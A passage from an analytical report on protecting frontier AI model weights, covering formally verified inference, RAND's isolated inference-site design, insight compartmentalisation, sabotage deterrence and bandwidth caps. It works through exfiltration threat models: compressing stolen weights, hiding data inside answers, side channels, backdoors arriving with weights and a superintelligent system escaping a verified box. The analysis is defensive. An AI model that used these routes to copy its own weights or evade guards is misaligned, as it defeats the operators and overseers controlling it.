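The engineers may also have proved the wrong property. A guard that only counts bytes will release 60,000 bytes of stolen weights as readily as 60,000 bytes of advice. A proof about the guard also doesn't cover radio signals from the accelerators, or a device hidden inside a server, which MIRI warns even a trained inspector might not find. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that a superintelligent system could probably escape a formally verified box through side channels.

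Researchers have begun to prove such properties for real AI software. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, describes two examples from December. In one, researchers proved that a program compiled from llama2.c, simple public code for running Meta's Llama 2 models, cannot create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weight values, provided the weights follow the layout of the supported model.

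The other proof covers a service that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, and shows that each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model. This is hard to guarantee because a server keeps intermediate results in memory while it writes an answer. Leftovers from one user's medical question could affect another user's answer, even if the program only read memory it was allowed to read.

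### From an unacceptable loss to a circuit

Designers have to decide which properties matter before proving anything. In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" approach, they start with the site's purpose and what it must protect, then work down to the hardware, including only the features that the purpose requires.

For example, a designer might start from the goal of keeping the weights from outsiders. The machines that hold the weights may therefore send out only answers, so the exit needs a guard that enforces a daily limit on output. The guard needs a circuit that adds, a circuit that compares and somewhere to store the total. The designer leaves out remote login and a settings page because the guard doesn't need them. A reviewer can then ask which goal each part of the circuit serves and remove any part that serves none.

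Leaving features out also makes the proofs easier. A commenter on the post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argued that engineers should design systems from the start to make their safety formally verifiable.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, the March 2026 slides that begin with unacceptable losses, applies similar reasoning to a whole facility. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosts the slides, but one presenter, Steve Comer, works at RAND, and the other, William Young, is a consultant who has advised RAND's AI security centre. Their agreement with RAND's August design is therefore not independent support for it.

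Comer and Young used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that Young adapted for security. After listing the losses, an STPA team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The team then looks for commands that would cause a loss in some circumstances, and writes a constraint to prevent each one. In the guard example, the command "release the answer" is harmless until the day's total reaches the limit. After that it could cause a loss, so the constraint is that the guard must check the total before releasing an answer.

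Comer and Young treated the data centre as a kind of factory and made five main choices. The last column gives the likely drawback of each.

| Design question | Choice | What users and staff give up |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Delayed answers and intermittent service | Instant replies at any hour |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Quick updates, web searches and live data |
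| Equipment | Custom-built for one purpose | Cheaper standard products |
| Movement of materials | Restricted physical inputs | Routine deliveries and easy repairs |
| People | As few as possible on site | A technician nearby when something breaks |

Comer and Young challenge the gradual approach that NIST and FAI favour. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", but they offer no measurements comparing this with building a dedicated facility.

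Their method also depends heavily on who carries it out. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a multi-year government project that had used STPA on an important information system. The project had fully addressed none of the audit's 70 items and had not addressed 57 of them at all. The engineers were talented and used the right terms, but they had skipped most of the required work. They had no formal training in STPA and no one experienced to guide them.

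The audit was slightly harsh, because it used a standard that did not exist until March 2025. Both presenters also have a stake in the method, since Thomas helped develop it and Young created its security version. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that a list of losses is enough to produce a secure building.

### The path of a question

Suppose an official wants to know which hospitals to evacuate first if a river floods. In this simplified example, the site has three partitions: one receives questions, one runs the model and one releases answers.

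The official types the question at a dedicated terminal and attaches a flood forecast as text. The terminal encrypts and signs the message. The receiving partition decrypts it, confirms that the official is allowed to use the site, and checks the message's format and length. It then numbers the question and sends it through a diode to the model. An attacker who took over the receiving partition could read or alter questions but would find no weights there.

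The model cannot search the web, so it relies on the question and material the operator loaded beforehand. It writes an answer, and the software clears the question from memory before starting the next one. The answer passes through another diode to the releasing partition. A third diode carries the numbers of accepted questions from the receiving partition to the releasing partition, so that the guard can block any answer that doesn't match an accepted question. The guard also checks the answer's length and the day's total. The releasing partition then encrypts the answer and sends it to the official's terminal.

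None of these steps checks whether the advice is good. The flood forecast might contain hidden text that makes the model recommend the wrong hospital, and the guard would still release that answer.

Some commercial services already use confidential computing for a simpler kind of protection, called private inference. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the hardware signs a certificate identifying the code on the protected machine. The user's device can check this certificate before sending an encrypted question. OpenAI announced in November that it was testing such a service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic described a similar approach that can protect both the user's data and the model.

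In these services, the protected machine receives questions and returns answers over an ordinary network, so security depends on its chips and software. In November the provider Phala disclosed that an attacker could read users' requests even though the protective hardware was working as designed. Kang's group audited six such systems and found nine recurring types of failure. In one type, the checks passed although the wrong model was running. A diode would not fix that fault, but it would still block traffic in the forbidden direction if the software around it failed.

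### Who could use such a site

RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

A programming agent that constantly downloads software would be almost useless in such a facility. An intelligence analyst who summarises classified reports would lose much less, because the reports can arrive in batches and the analyst probably works on an isolated network already. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) also make a strategic case for air-gapped AI, citing concerns about the security and privacy of cloud models.

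Fixed software keeps out malicious updates but also delays useful ones. If someone found a serious flaw in the software that runs the model, the operator would have to check a new version, repeat any proofs that the change affected and carry it in on physical media. Installing a newer model would also require a controlled delivery.

Repairs are easier to plan for. A site with 400 accelerators would lose 20 a year if 5 per cent failed annually. If the operator installed 40 spares at the start, the site could run for about two years before a technician had to replace an accelerator, although other equipment could still break.

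Emergency response is the least convincing of RAND's recommended uses. Rescue services need answers immediately, often while power and communications are failing. But RAND's stated goals are confidentiality and integrity, and Comer and Young's version allows for delays and interruptions. Such a site would be more useful for preparing evacuation plans months before a flood than for directing rescuers during one.

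Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty might also want models confined to a few secure sites, because monitoring how people use a model requires watching every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes keeping the weights in a small number of places, perhaps the data centre that trained the model and a few others. Another country would have to be able to verify the security of these sites, and according to the paper, protection against the strongest states could take many years to achieve.

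### Whether the technology is ready

RAND's claim that engineers could build a site today is reasonable for many of the parts. Data diodes and guards are established products. Amazon's cloud business already uses formal methods on its distributed systems, according to *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

Kang's proofs are also encouraging, but they cover small models. Qwen3-0.6B has about 600 million weights, whereas a two-terabyte model that stores each weight in one byte has two trillion, more than 3,000 times as many. The number of weights may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since the llama2.c proof already covers any values in the supported layout. The software is probably harder, because a leading model runs across many accelerators and depends on large amounts of driver and networking code, some of which chip makers keep secret.

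RAND's partitions make the job more manageable because engineers can limit how much data leaves by concentrating their proofs on the guards and protocols, without proving every line of a chip driver correct. But a flaw in the driver could still produce wrong answers, or hide small pieces of the weights in answers that the guard allows.

In July 2026, a month before RAND published its design, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported how more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and research had ranked the work still to be done. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for protecting weights eighth in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Several of the researchers who wrote the paper work at RAND. Others work at Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories and could profit from some of the recommendations.

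The two RAND publications are compatible if "proven" describes the individual parts. But a diode that has worked for years in a ministry and a guard whose proof is correct are not evidence that hundreds of accelerators can run reliably behind them. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that the plans are not yet ready to build from.

No organisation appears to have built a site to RAND's design or published what one would cost. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars is for full-scale SL5 sites, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a building with a few hundred accelerators. Much of the money would probably go on designing the custom equipment and proving it correct, work that later sites built to the same plan could reuse. If, to use invented figures, that work cost $200 million and each building another $100 million, one site would cost $300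 million, but four would average $150 million each. That would be a reason to build several sites to the same plan, although a flaw in the plan would then affect all of them.

### Protecting the model before it arrives

A secure inference site cannot protect weights stolen during training. The leading American laboratories are reportedly at or just below SL3. Thiergart and colleagues also place training inside the Weight Enclaves, which is partly why their design is harder to build.

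Adding a secure site can increase the overall risk of theft. If a thief has a 20 per cent chance per year of stealing the weights from the developer's cluster and an independent 1 per cent chance of stealing them from the secure site, the chance of at least one theft is 20.8 per cent. The risk falls to 1 per cent only if the developer erases every other copy after the move, which a company that sells the same model to the public will not do.

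Sabotage during training creates a similar problem, because a hidden backdoor would arrive with the weights and the site's diodes and proofs would not remove it. The operator can test the model before installing it, but may not find the input that triggers the backdoor.

The delivery also needs protection. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one attempt, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, which is meant to let a model's weights run only on hardware the owner has approved. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it does not yet show that the system would resist an attacker.

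A secure site would still have some value after a model's weights were stolen. A foreign state could run its own copy, but could not use that copy to read an intelligence analyst's questions or change the answers the analyst receives. This may be the best reason for a government to build a secure site if it wants to use a widely sold model for classified work. A laboratory with a valuable unreleased model needs to secure its training cluster first.

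## The case that stronger facilities will not be enough

Even if a laboratory built the whole SL5 Network to specification, a rival state could still outlast the laboratory's defences, learn its methods from an engineer there, or bomb its power supply. Sceptics therefore expect less from stronger facilities than the designers do, and some worry that a very secretive laboratory would itself be dangerous.

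### Whether any system can hold out for years

Some of RAND's experts believed in 2024 that nobody can protect a file in daily use from a state that makes stealing it a top priority and keeps trying for years. RAND itself claimed only that SL5 "could plausibly" defeat most such operations. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same wording for the top level of their own scale, but wrote "likely" for every level below it.

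The argument is that a model in use has to exist in readable form on working chips, and that people have to repair those chips, update the software and send in questions. Each task gives an attacker an opening, and the attacker needs only one of these openings to work over several years.

Companies may also ask for the highest level of protection, refuse it once they learn what it involves, and buy something weaker under the same name. The SL5 draft may already show the beginnings of this, since it calls the Weight Enclaves air-gapped even though requests go in and answers come out. A laboratory that accepted the sceptics' argument would spend less on securing its facilities and more on preparing for the aftermath of a theft, for example by helping others fix software that a stolen model could attack. Few companies will plan for this, because they would have to admit that their defences will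 probably fail.

The reply is that a site can be worth building even if it eventually fails. Suppose a state has a 40 per cent chance per year of stealing a model's weights. The weights then have only a 36 per cent chance of staying safe for two years. But if newer models overtake this one after nine months, the site mainly has to protect the weights for those nine months, and the chance of that is about 68 per cent.

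Detection helps too. Repeated attempts favour an attacker who can keep trying, but each step of an attack also gives the defender another chance to notice it. If an attack takes 30 steps and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 60 per cent. The operator can then disconnect the site, replace its encryption keys and warn the government. This assumes that somebody investigates the alarm, which often doesn't happen. Volt Typhoon, for example, spent five years inside some American networks.

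So the objection rules out any promise of permanent secrecy, but it is a much weaker argument against trying to protect a model while it is ahead of its rivals. It applies most strongly to secrets that stay valuable for many years, such as some algorithmic insights.

### Why an idea is harder to keep than a file

Others can reproduce a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation or through people who know how the model was made. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method of RAND's 2024 report on weights to the loss of algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in May 2025, and interviewed eight people at greater length.

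These insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance. At that rate, three years of progress cuts the requirement to about one twenty-third. A developer three years behind could get the same reduction by stealing the techniques, if it had the chips, data and engineers to use them.

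A stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give the thief one working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. A rival that had obtained this method before it was published could have made each of its own models more useful without stealing any weights.

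Some of the most important insights are very short. Workshop participants thought an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A description of 1,000 characters is about two billion times smaller than a two-terabyte file of weights. It is also shorter than the model's ordinary answers, so a limit on outgoing data cannot stop it.

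The study lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones are former employees, elicitation (drawing out secrets in conversation), surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away. The experts thought even an amateur could exploit some of the 44, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend mostly on the defender's mistakes. They worried most about human sources. Laboratories have also created a new route by giving internal coding assistants access to the whole codebase, which may reveal one team's secrets to another.

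Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to RAND's five grades of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it and the measures for protecting model weights at the same level.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private test copies of models, intrusion detection | Minimal |
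| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | Cryptographic barriers between compartments, strict travel rules, reporting of relationships, false information planted to trace leaks | Likely to change how the organisation works |
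| ISL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Vetted staff, no remote work, living quarters on site, nobody working in two top compartments | Severe |

The central idea is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access to as few as possible. If 1,000 employees know a secret and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of leaking it, the chance of a leak within a year is about 63 per cent. If only 50 know it, the chance is about 5 per cent.

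This protection can slow research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. At ISL5, a laboratory that put its data methods and its training algorithms in separate top compartments could not let anyone work on both. The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, though most on each side accepted both the need for strong security and the burden it would impose. More evidence about either is therefore unlikely to settle the question, which depends on how much a particular secret is worth.

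Some secrets lose their value quickly. Another laboratory may discover an insight independently within a few weeks, and outsiders can sometimes work one out from a model's behaviour. Even so, the study greatly weakens any claim that a secure data centre protects a laboratory's lead. The centre protects the model's weights, but many of the people who know how to make the next model may never need to enter it.

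### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

A state that cannot steal a rival's AI may decide to stop it instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this threat could restrain every state. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

The argument starts from the danger to other countries if one country builds a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The country might use the system to dominate the others, or might lose control of it. A rival that sees both outcomes as threats to its survival has a reason to act before the project succeeds.

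A rival state also has the means to interfere, because the largest training sites use enormous amounts of power and are hard to hide. It could start by spying, then covertly corrupt training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or, in an extreme case, bomb the site. Since every government can expect this response, none can count on winning a race for sole control, and each has a reason to hold back or negotiate.

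Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes the great powers' position. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by clarifying how a conflict would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

Hardened sites could weaken this restraint. Suppose a government thinks that sole control of superintelligence is worth $3 trillion and that the attempt would cost $1 trillion. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, its expected gain is $600 billion, which is less than the cost. If better defences cut the rivals' chance to 30 per cent, the expected gain rises to $2.1 trillion and the attempt looks worthwhile. The figures are invented, but any defence that makes sabotage less likely to succeed also makes the attempt more attractive.

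A rival that saw such a site under construction might therefore attack before its defences were ready. It might also use more violent methods. An air gap blocks remote sabotage of the computers but cannot stop a missile, so a government that had lost its covert options would have to choose between bombing the site and letting the project go ahead.

A site can protect its weights and still be possible to shut down, though. One that met SL5 could still depend on a few exposed power lines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want better security for weights, to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups. A government could follow both pieces of advice by guarding the weights closely and leaving the power supply vulnerable, although a laboratory that had spent billions on chips would object.

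Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work even against ordinary data centres. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. To sabotage an AI project, a government would have to strike first, possibly against a nuclear power, because of what it believed a computer program was about to become. Governments have no agreed test for when a project becomes intolerable, and a laboratory could make the decisive advance with a better algorithm, without building anything that satellites could detect.

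A successful attack might delay training by only a few months, since a developer with copies of its checkpoints in several places could resume elsewhere. A government that expected sabotage might also mistake a run of ordinary hardware faults for an attack and retaliate.

The criticisms are strong enough that no laboratory should leave its site weak to keep the peace. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang identify a real drawback of hardening. Rivals will fear a site more if they can neither inspect nor disrupt it, and stronger defences will not reduce that fear.

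### Deterring attacks on American AI

The American debate is more often about deterring the attackers. In their July 2026 agenda for the field, Gekker and colleagues report that a national AI deterrence strategy ranked first in importance among 68 possible projects. The strategy would set out how the United States would respond, for instance with sanctions, if a foreign state stole model weights or sabotaged AI infrastructure. Most of it would stay secret, but a shorter public statement would make the threat of a response clear without committing the government to a specific one.

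People who make this case think the government has never said how it would respond to an attack on the most valuable AI systems because private companies own them. A foreign government may therefore assume that it can steal a model without serious consequences.

But the top ranking is weak evidence. The workshop that scored importance had fourteen participants, who did not have to score every project. They rated projects from 1 to 5, and the organisers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. The deterrence strategy's published average, 46.89, is possible only if nine people scored it and four of them gave it a 5. If one of the four had given it a 4, its average would have been 36.89 and it would have dropped from first place to seventh. Its scores also varied more than those of a typical project.

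Deterrence did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which the organisers calculated by dividing importance by the effort required and by the number of existing efforts plus one. It scored 0.18, against 2.29 for a shared library of security guidance. The library came out ahead because it would take far less work. Its importance score was only 8.75, so the result doesn't show that it would do more to stop a foreign state.

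A deterrence policy also needs the government to identify the attacker. Gekker and colleagues think American agencies can generally do this for major cyber operations but find it harder to publish convincing proof. Naming AI sites as strategic assets could backfire by drawing attention to their value and vulnerability.

This policy conflicts with the one that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to restrain American laboratories. If Washington persuaded its rivals that it would retaliate too severely for sabotage to be worthwhile, that threat would no longer be credible. Its rivals could also threaten retaliation to protect their own projects. A government that wants to deter theft but still allow some mutual restraint might threaten a heavier response to stealing model weights than to disrupting a training run.

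Neither kind of deterrence replaces security at the site. A government can punish a theft only if somebody detects it, and punishment does not get the weights back.

### AI that finds flaws within hours

Designers have generally treated unknown software flaws as scarce. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, buyers pay between $10,000 and $2.5 million for one. A 2017 RAND study found that these flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after an exploit developer found them. AI may be changing this faster than data centre planners expected.

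On 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told a Senate hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He said the information came from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency. The tool was Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

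An unnamed US official gave the news agency a much more cautious account than Warner's on 23 June. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. The model had found certain flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

Warner was also repeating something second-hand. The official page for the hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from an industry association and three research organisations, and Rudd is not among them. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press. The number of systems the testers examined and the access they gave the model at the start do not appear to be public. The starting access matters because a test that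 begins with the source code is far easier than one that begins outside the building.

The official's account confirms both the test and its speed, but it does not establish that Mythos could have broken into an air-gapped network from outside. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the government in June about restrictions on Anthropic's models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, attackers who are denied Mythos will still be able to get the same ability elsewhere.

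A better-documented test concerns the period between a fix's publication and its installation, when attackers can learn from the fix where the flaw was and target anyone who has not yet installed it. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos flaws in Windows and the Firefox browser that had become public after the model's training data ended. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos produced its first working demonstration against the core of Windows within 31 minutes. It crashed the system with 18 of the 21 Windows flaws and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours.

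Faster attacks are a particular problem for an isolated site, where staff have to check each update and carry it in by hand. Suppose that takes 30 days. If attackers used to need two weeks to turn a published fix into an attack, the site was exposed for 16 days. If they now need six hours, it is exposed for almost the whole 30. An air gap makes the flaw harder to reach, but an insider or a poisoned file could still reach it.

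Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. If they do so quickly, the secret flaws that a state has stockpiled will become useless sooner, and its intelligence service may lose some of its most expensive tools. This mainly protects software that someone still maintains. Power and cooling plants often contain old equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes, and that equipment becomes easier to attack as models improve.

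Classified government networks usually run a lot of ordinary software, but a Weight Enclave or a RAND inference site would run very little. The Mythos tests are therefore a stronger argument for removing software, and for barriers such as data diodes that do not depend on software, than for abandoning secure facilities.

### What secrecy and lost speed cost

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a powerful model is safe. A university researcher cannot test a model that never leaves a Weight Enclave. Staff will tell journalists less if their employer reviews their publications and social media posts, as it would at ISL4. RAND's scale includes protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards, but the false information a laboratory plants to catch a spy could just as easily identify an employee who wants to warn the public.

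Compartments could weaken oversight inside the laboratory too. Somebody investigating whether a model deceives its users may need to know how one team chose the training data and how another designed the rewards. A laboratory could give a few safety staff access to everything, but this would make them very attractive targets for a foreign intelligence service. It could also let vetted inspectors examine the model in the secure area and publish their conclusions without technical details.

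The people who control access to a closed model gain power over everyone else. When Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, Fortune (2026) observed that the decision gave a single company unusual power, even though Anthropic was consulting the US government. A hardened site would strengthen that control, because outsiders could no longer rely on leaks or competition to spread the model's abilities. Government ownership would move the power to officials without necessarily making it more accountable.

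Restrictions can also harm defenders. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling both models for all customers. The cybersecurity experts warned in their letter that taking away some of the best defensive tools without good reason was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly. Keeping the models behind an air gap would have had much the same effect on a hospital that wanted to use them to check its software.

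Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a laboratory should keep secret. A technique that improves models' medical reasoning may do more good if everyone has it, but one that makes biological weapons easier to build clearly would not. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for a few dangerous abilities than for everything a laboratory knows.

Lost speed matters most to those who want security in order to stay ahead of a rival. Suppose a laboratory leads by one year and strict security makes it 20 per cent slower, while the rival keeps its pace. Even if the rival steals nothing, the lead shrinks to about seven months after two years and disappears after five.

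The security is still worth having if theft is likely enough. Suppose a successful theft would wipe out the lead completely, and that strict security leaves a 10 per cent chance of such a theft over the two years. The laboratory's expected lead is then 90 per cent of 0.6 years, or 0.54 years. Without the security, it would keep its full one-year lead if nobody stole its work, so the security increases its expected lead only if the chance of theft would otherwise exceed 46 per cent. If the slowdown were 5 per cent, that threshold would be 19 per cent.

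## Can the weights be kept in while the laboratory keeps working?

A laboratory that wants to keep its lead needs to stop thieves without slowing its researchers much. The most promising protection is a bandwidth cap, a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave a protected area each second. The weights are so much larger than answers or test results that a connection can be too slow for copying them but still fast enough for much of the laboratory's work.

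Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out the idea of capping uploads at length in February 2024. Its author guessed that a cap had a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing attackers to get past the building's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. Thiergart and colleagues put a cap on the boundary of every Weight Enclave, the most isolated part of their network, so that it would work even if nobody noticed the theft. They have not chosen a figure for the cap, and they warn that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs researchers need.

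### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs to copy the weights over the network is

T = S / (k × f × R)

where T is in seconds, S is the size of the weights in bits and R is the cap in bits per second. The thief can make the file k times smaller by compressing it, and can use a share f of the connection unseen.

For a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, S is 8 × 10^12 bits. If the thief cannot compress the file but can use the whole connection, k and f are both 1. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, the theft would then take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 10 kilobits per second, which is slower than a 1990s dial-up modem, it would take about 25 years.

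Compression can shorten these times greatly. Companies usually want a compressed model to keep running efficiently, which limits how far they can compress it, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about a sixteenth of its original size. After retraining, it scored 54.9 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 56.5 for the original. The original weights took up two bytes each, so k would be about 8 for weights already stored at one byte.

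They suspect that larger models can be compressed much further, perhaps 160 times, which would make k about 80. But they based that projection on errors in the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, and did not test the model's abilities. Their results for a 7-billion-parameter model are less alarming. When it was compressed about ten times, its score on the same test fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, where guessing scores about 25. However, they retrained it only a twentieth as much as the smaller model, and a state could do far more. A k of 8 is a sensible planning assumption, with 80 as a speculative worst case.

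The share f is harder to estimate. A thief who took the whole connection would soon be noticed, because no genuine answers could leave. But an operator has to set the cap above average use to cope with busy periods. If the cap is five times the average, a thief could fill the other four-fifths without delaying anyone, and might go unnoticed unless the operator also watches the total volume. Hiding stolen data inside answers that look genuine is slower, and Brown and colleagues assume that at most a tenth of the output could carry it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to estimate whether the approved model actually produced each piece of an answer, which limits how much data a thief could hide there.

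The table uses the worst case, f = 1. If the thief can use only a tenth of the connection, every theft takes ten times as long.

| Cap per second | Theft with no compression | Theft with k = 8 | Theft with k = 80 | Words of plain text per second | Words of compressed text per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 12 days | 28 hours | 21,000 | 440,000 |
| 100 kilobits | 2.5 years | 116 days | 12 days | 2,100 | 44,000 |
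| 10 kilobits | 25 years | 3.2 years | 116 days | 210 | 4,400 |

If newer models overtake this one after nine months, only the lowest cap protects it for long enough against a thief who compresses the weights eightfold. None of the three caps protects it for long enough against eightyfold compression, unless the thief has to hide and f is small.

### How much useful work fits through

A word of plain English text takes about 48 bits, including the space after it. The lowest cap lets through 210 words a second, enough for about 50 people reading continuously at four words a second.

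A laboratory can do much better by compressing its text with the same small language model on both sides of the boundary. Both copies predict the next word, so the sender only has to transmit enough to correct the predictions. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). Using small models adapted to each subject, they compressed the text to about a tenth of a nominal 17 bits per token, or roughly 2.3 bits per word, and the receiver could recover every word. At that rate, more than 1,000 people could read at once through the lowest cap.

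Compression therefore helps both sides. If a laboratory sets its cap at exactly the rate it needs, compressing the text lets it lower the cap by a factor of about 21. Compared with a case where neither side compresses anything, the theft then takes 2.6 times as long if the thief compresses the weights eightfold, but about a quarter as long if the thief manages eightyfold.

The method works only if both copies of the small model calculate exactly the same probabilities, and tiny differences between chips can garble the rest of a message. The compression program also adds software to an enclave that is supposed to run as little code as possible.

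In another experiment, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the data much further. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafted an answer and asked ten yes-or-no questions about it. The larger Claude Opus answered them, so only ten bits had to cross the boundary. On problems that Haiku had first got wrong and a larger model had solved, Haiku then got between 7 and 72 per cent right, depending on the test. But on most of the tests it did about as well, or better, when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, it got 7.9 per cent right with Opus's answers and 6.5 per cent without them. The answering model could also see the correct solutions, which it could not in real use. Ten bits are therefore a poor substitute for letting researchers read the better model's full answer.

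Thiergart and colleagues suggest simpler ways to save bandwidth. The enclave could remove a model's reasoning from each answer, combine many results into one summary, or send out a plan for a less capable model to turn into code. If a model writes 5,000 words of reasoning before a 200-word reply, keeping the reasoning inside saves 96 per cent of the bandwidth. The laboratory would still want a person or another model to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the check would also have to run inside the enclave.

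Under a low cap, a laboratory should still be able to read answers, receive test scores and collect short programs. Automated research is less certain. Under the SL5 draft, experiments run outside the enclave, so every program the best model writes has to cross the boundary. The lowest cap, 4,400 words a second, would support 88 copies of the model if each sent out 50 words a second without pause. A laboratory that wanted tens of thousands of copies working at once would have to raise the cap, or move the experiments inside the enclave and accept much more software near the weights.

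### Serving millions of customers

Mass-market services produce too much text for a cap this low. The post *text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, by one of the researchers behind the Haiku study, estimates that OpenAI produces roughly a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A cap that let all this text out would let a thief copy the model in about a day. Compressing the text tenfold would allow a lower cap and extend that to ten days, but a thief who compressed the weights eightfold would then need only 30 hours. Splitting the customers between ten sites would allow a lower cap at each, but would mean guarding ten copies of the weights.

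Redwood Research had been more hopeful, at least about a laboratory's best model. It imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on earth. If the text compressed to 0.1 bits per token, all eight billion books would take up 10 terabytes, so a thief who used every bit the service sent would get only a tenth of the model. At the 1.7 bits per token that Rinberg and colleagues achieved, the books would take up about 170 terabytes, more than the weights. A small model trained to imitate the large one might compress the text further, but judging by Redwood Research's own experiment, it probably would not reach 0.1 bits per token without further measures.

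Pictures and sound make the problem far worse. Brown and colleagues put a compressed image at 1.5 megabytes, which would occupy the 10-kilobit connection for 20 minutes. They also modelled a theft from a public service by an attacker who controls 0.2 per cent of its users, hides data in a tenth of their output and compresses the weights by a factor of 32. Under their assumptions, the theft would take about 188 days if the service sends only text, and under four days if each user also receives one image a day. A company can partly avoid this problem by letting only text leave the protected servers and using a less valuable model outside them to turn the text into speech or pictures.

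In the same model, the longer a theft takes, the more likely it is to be detected. If the operator has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs 188 days succeeds 83 per cent of the time. Without compression, the theft would take about 6,000 days and succeed about once in 400 attempts. The daily detection rate is a guess, but a cap is clearly more useful if somebody is also watching the connection.

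A commercial laboratory can therefore still use a cap to give its security team days or weeks to detect a theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reported in May 2025 that the company had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, which help its systems spot and block unusual outgoing traffic. The company hoped eventually to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish undetected. A service for a few thousand researchers or officials could have a much stricter cap if they mostly need text.

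### Training across several sites and carrying disks

The cap makes ordinary training across several enclaves impractical. In a common method, each site works on different data, and the sites then combine the changes they calculate for every parameter. Each update contains about as many numbers as the model itself. At one byte per number, the trillion-parameter model's update would take 93 days to cross a 1-megabit connection, and training needs such exchanges continually.

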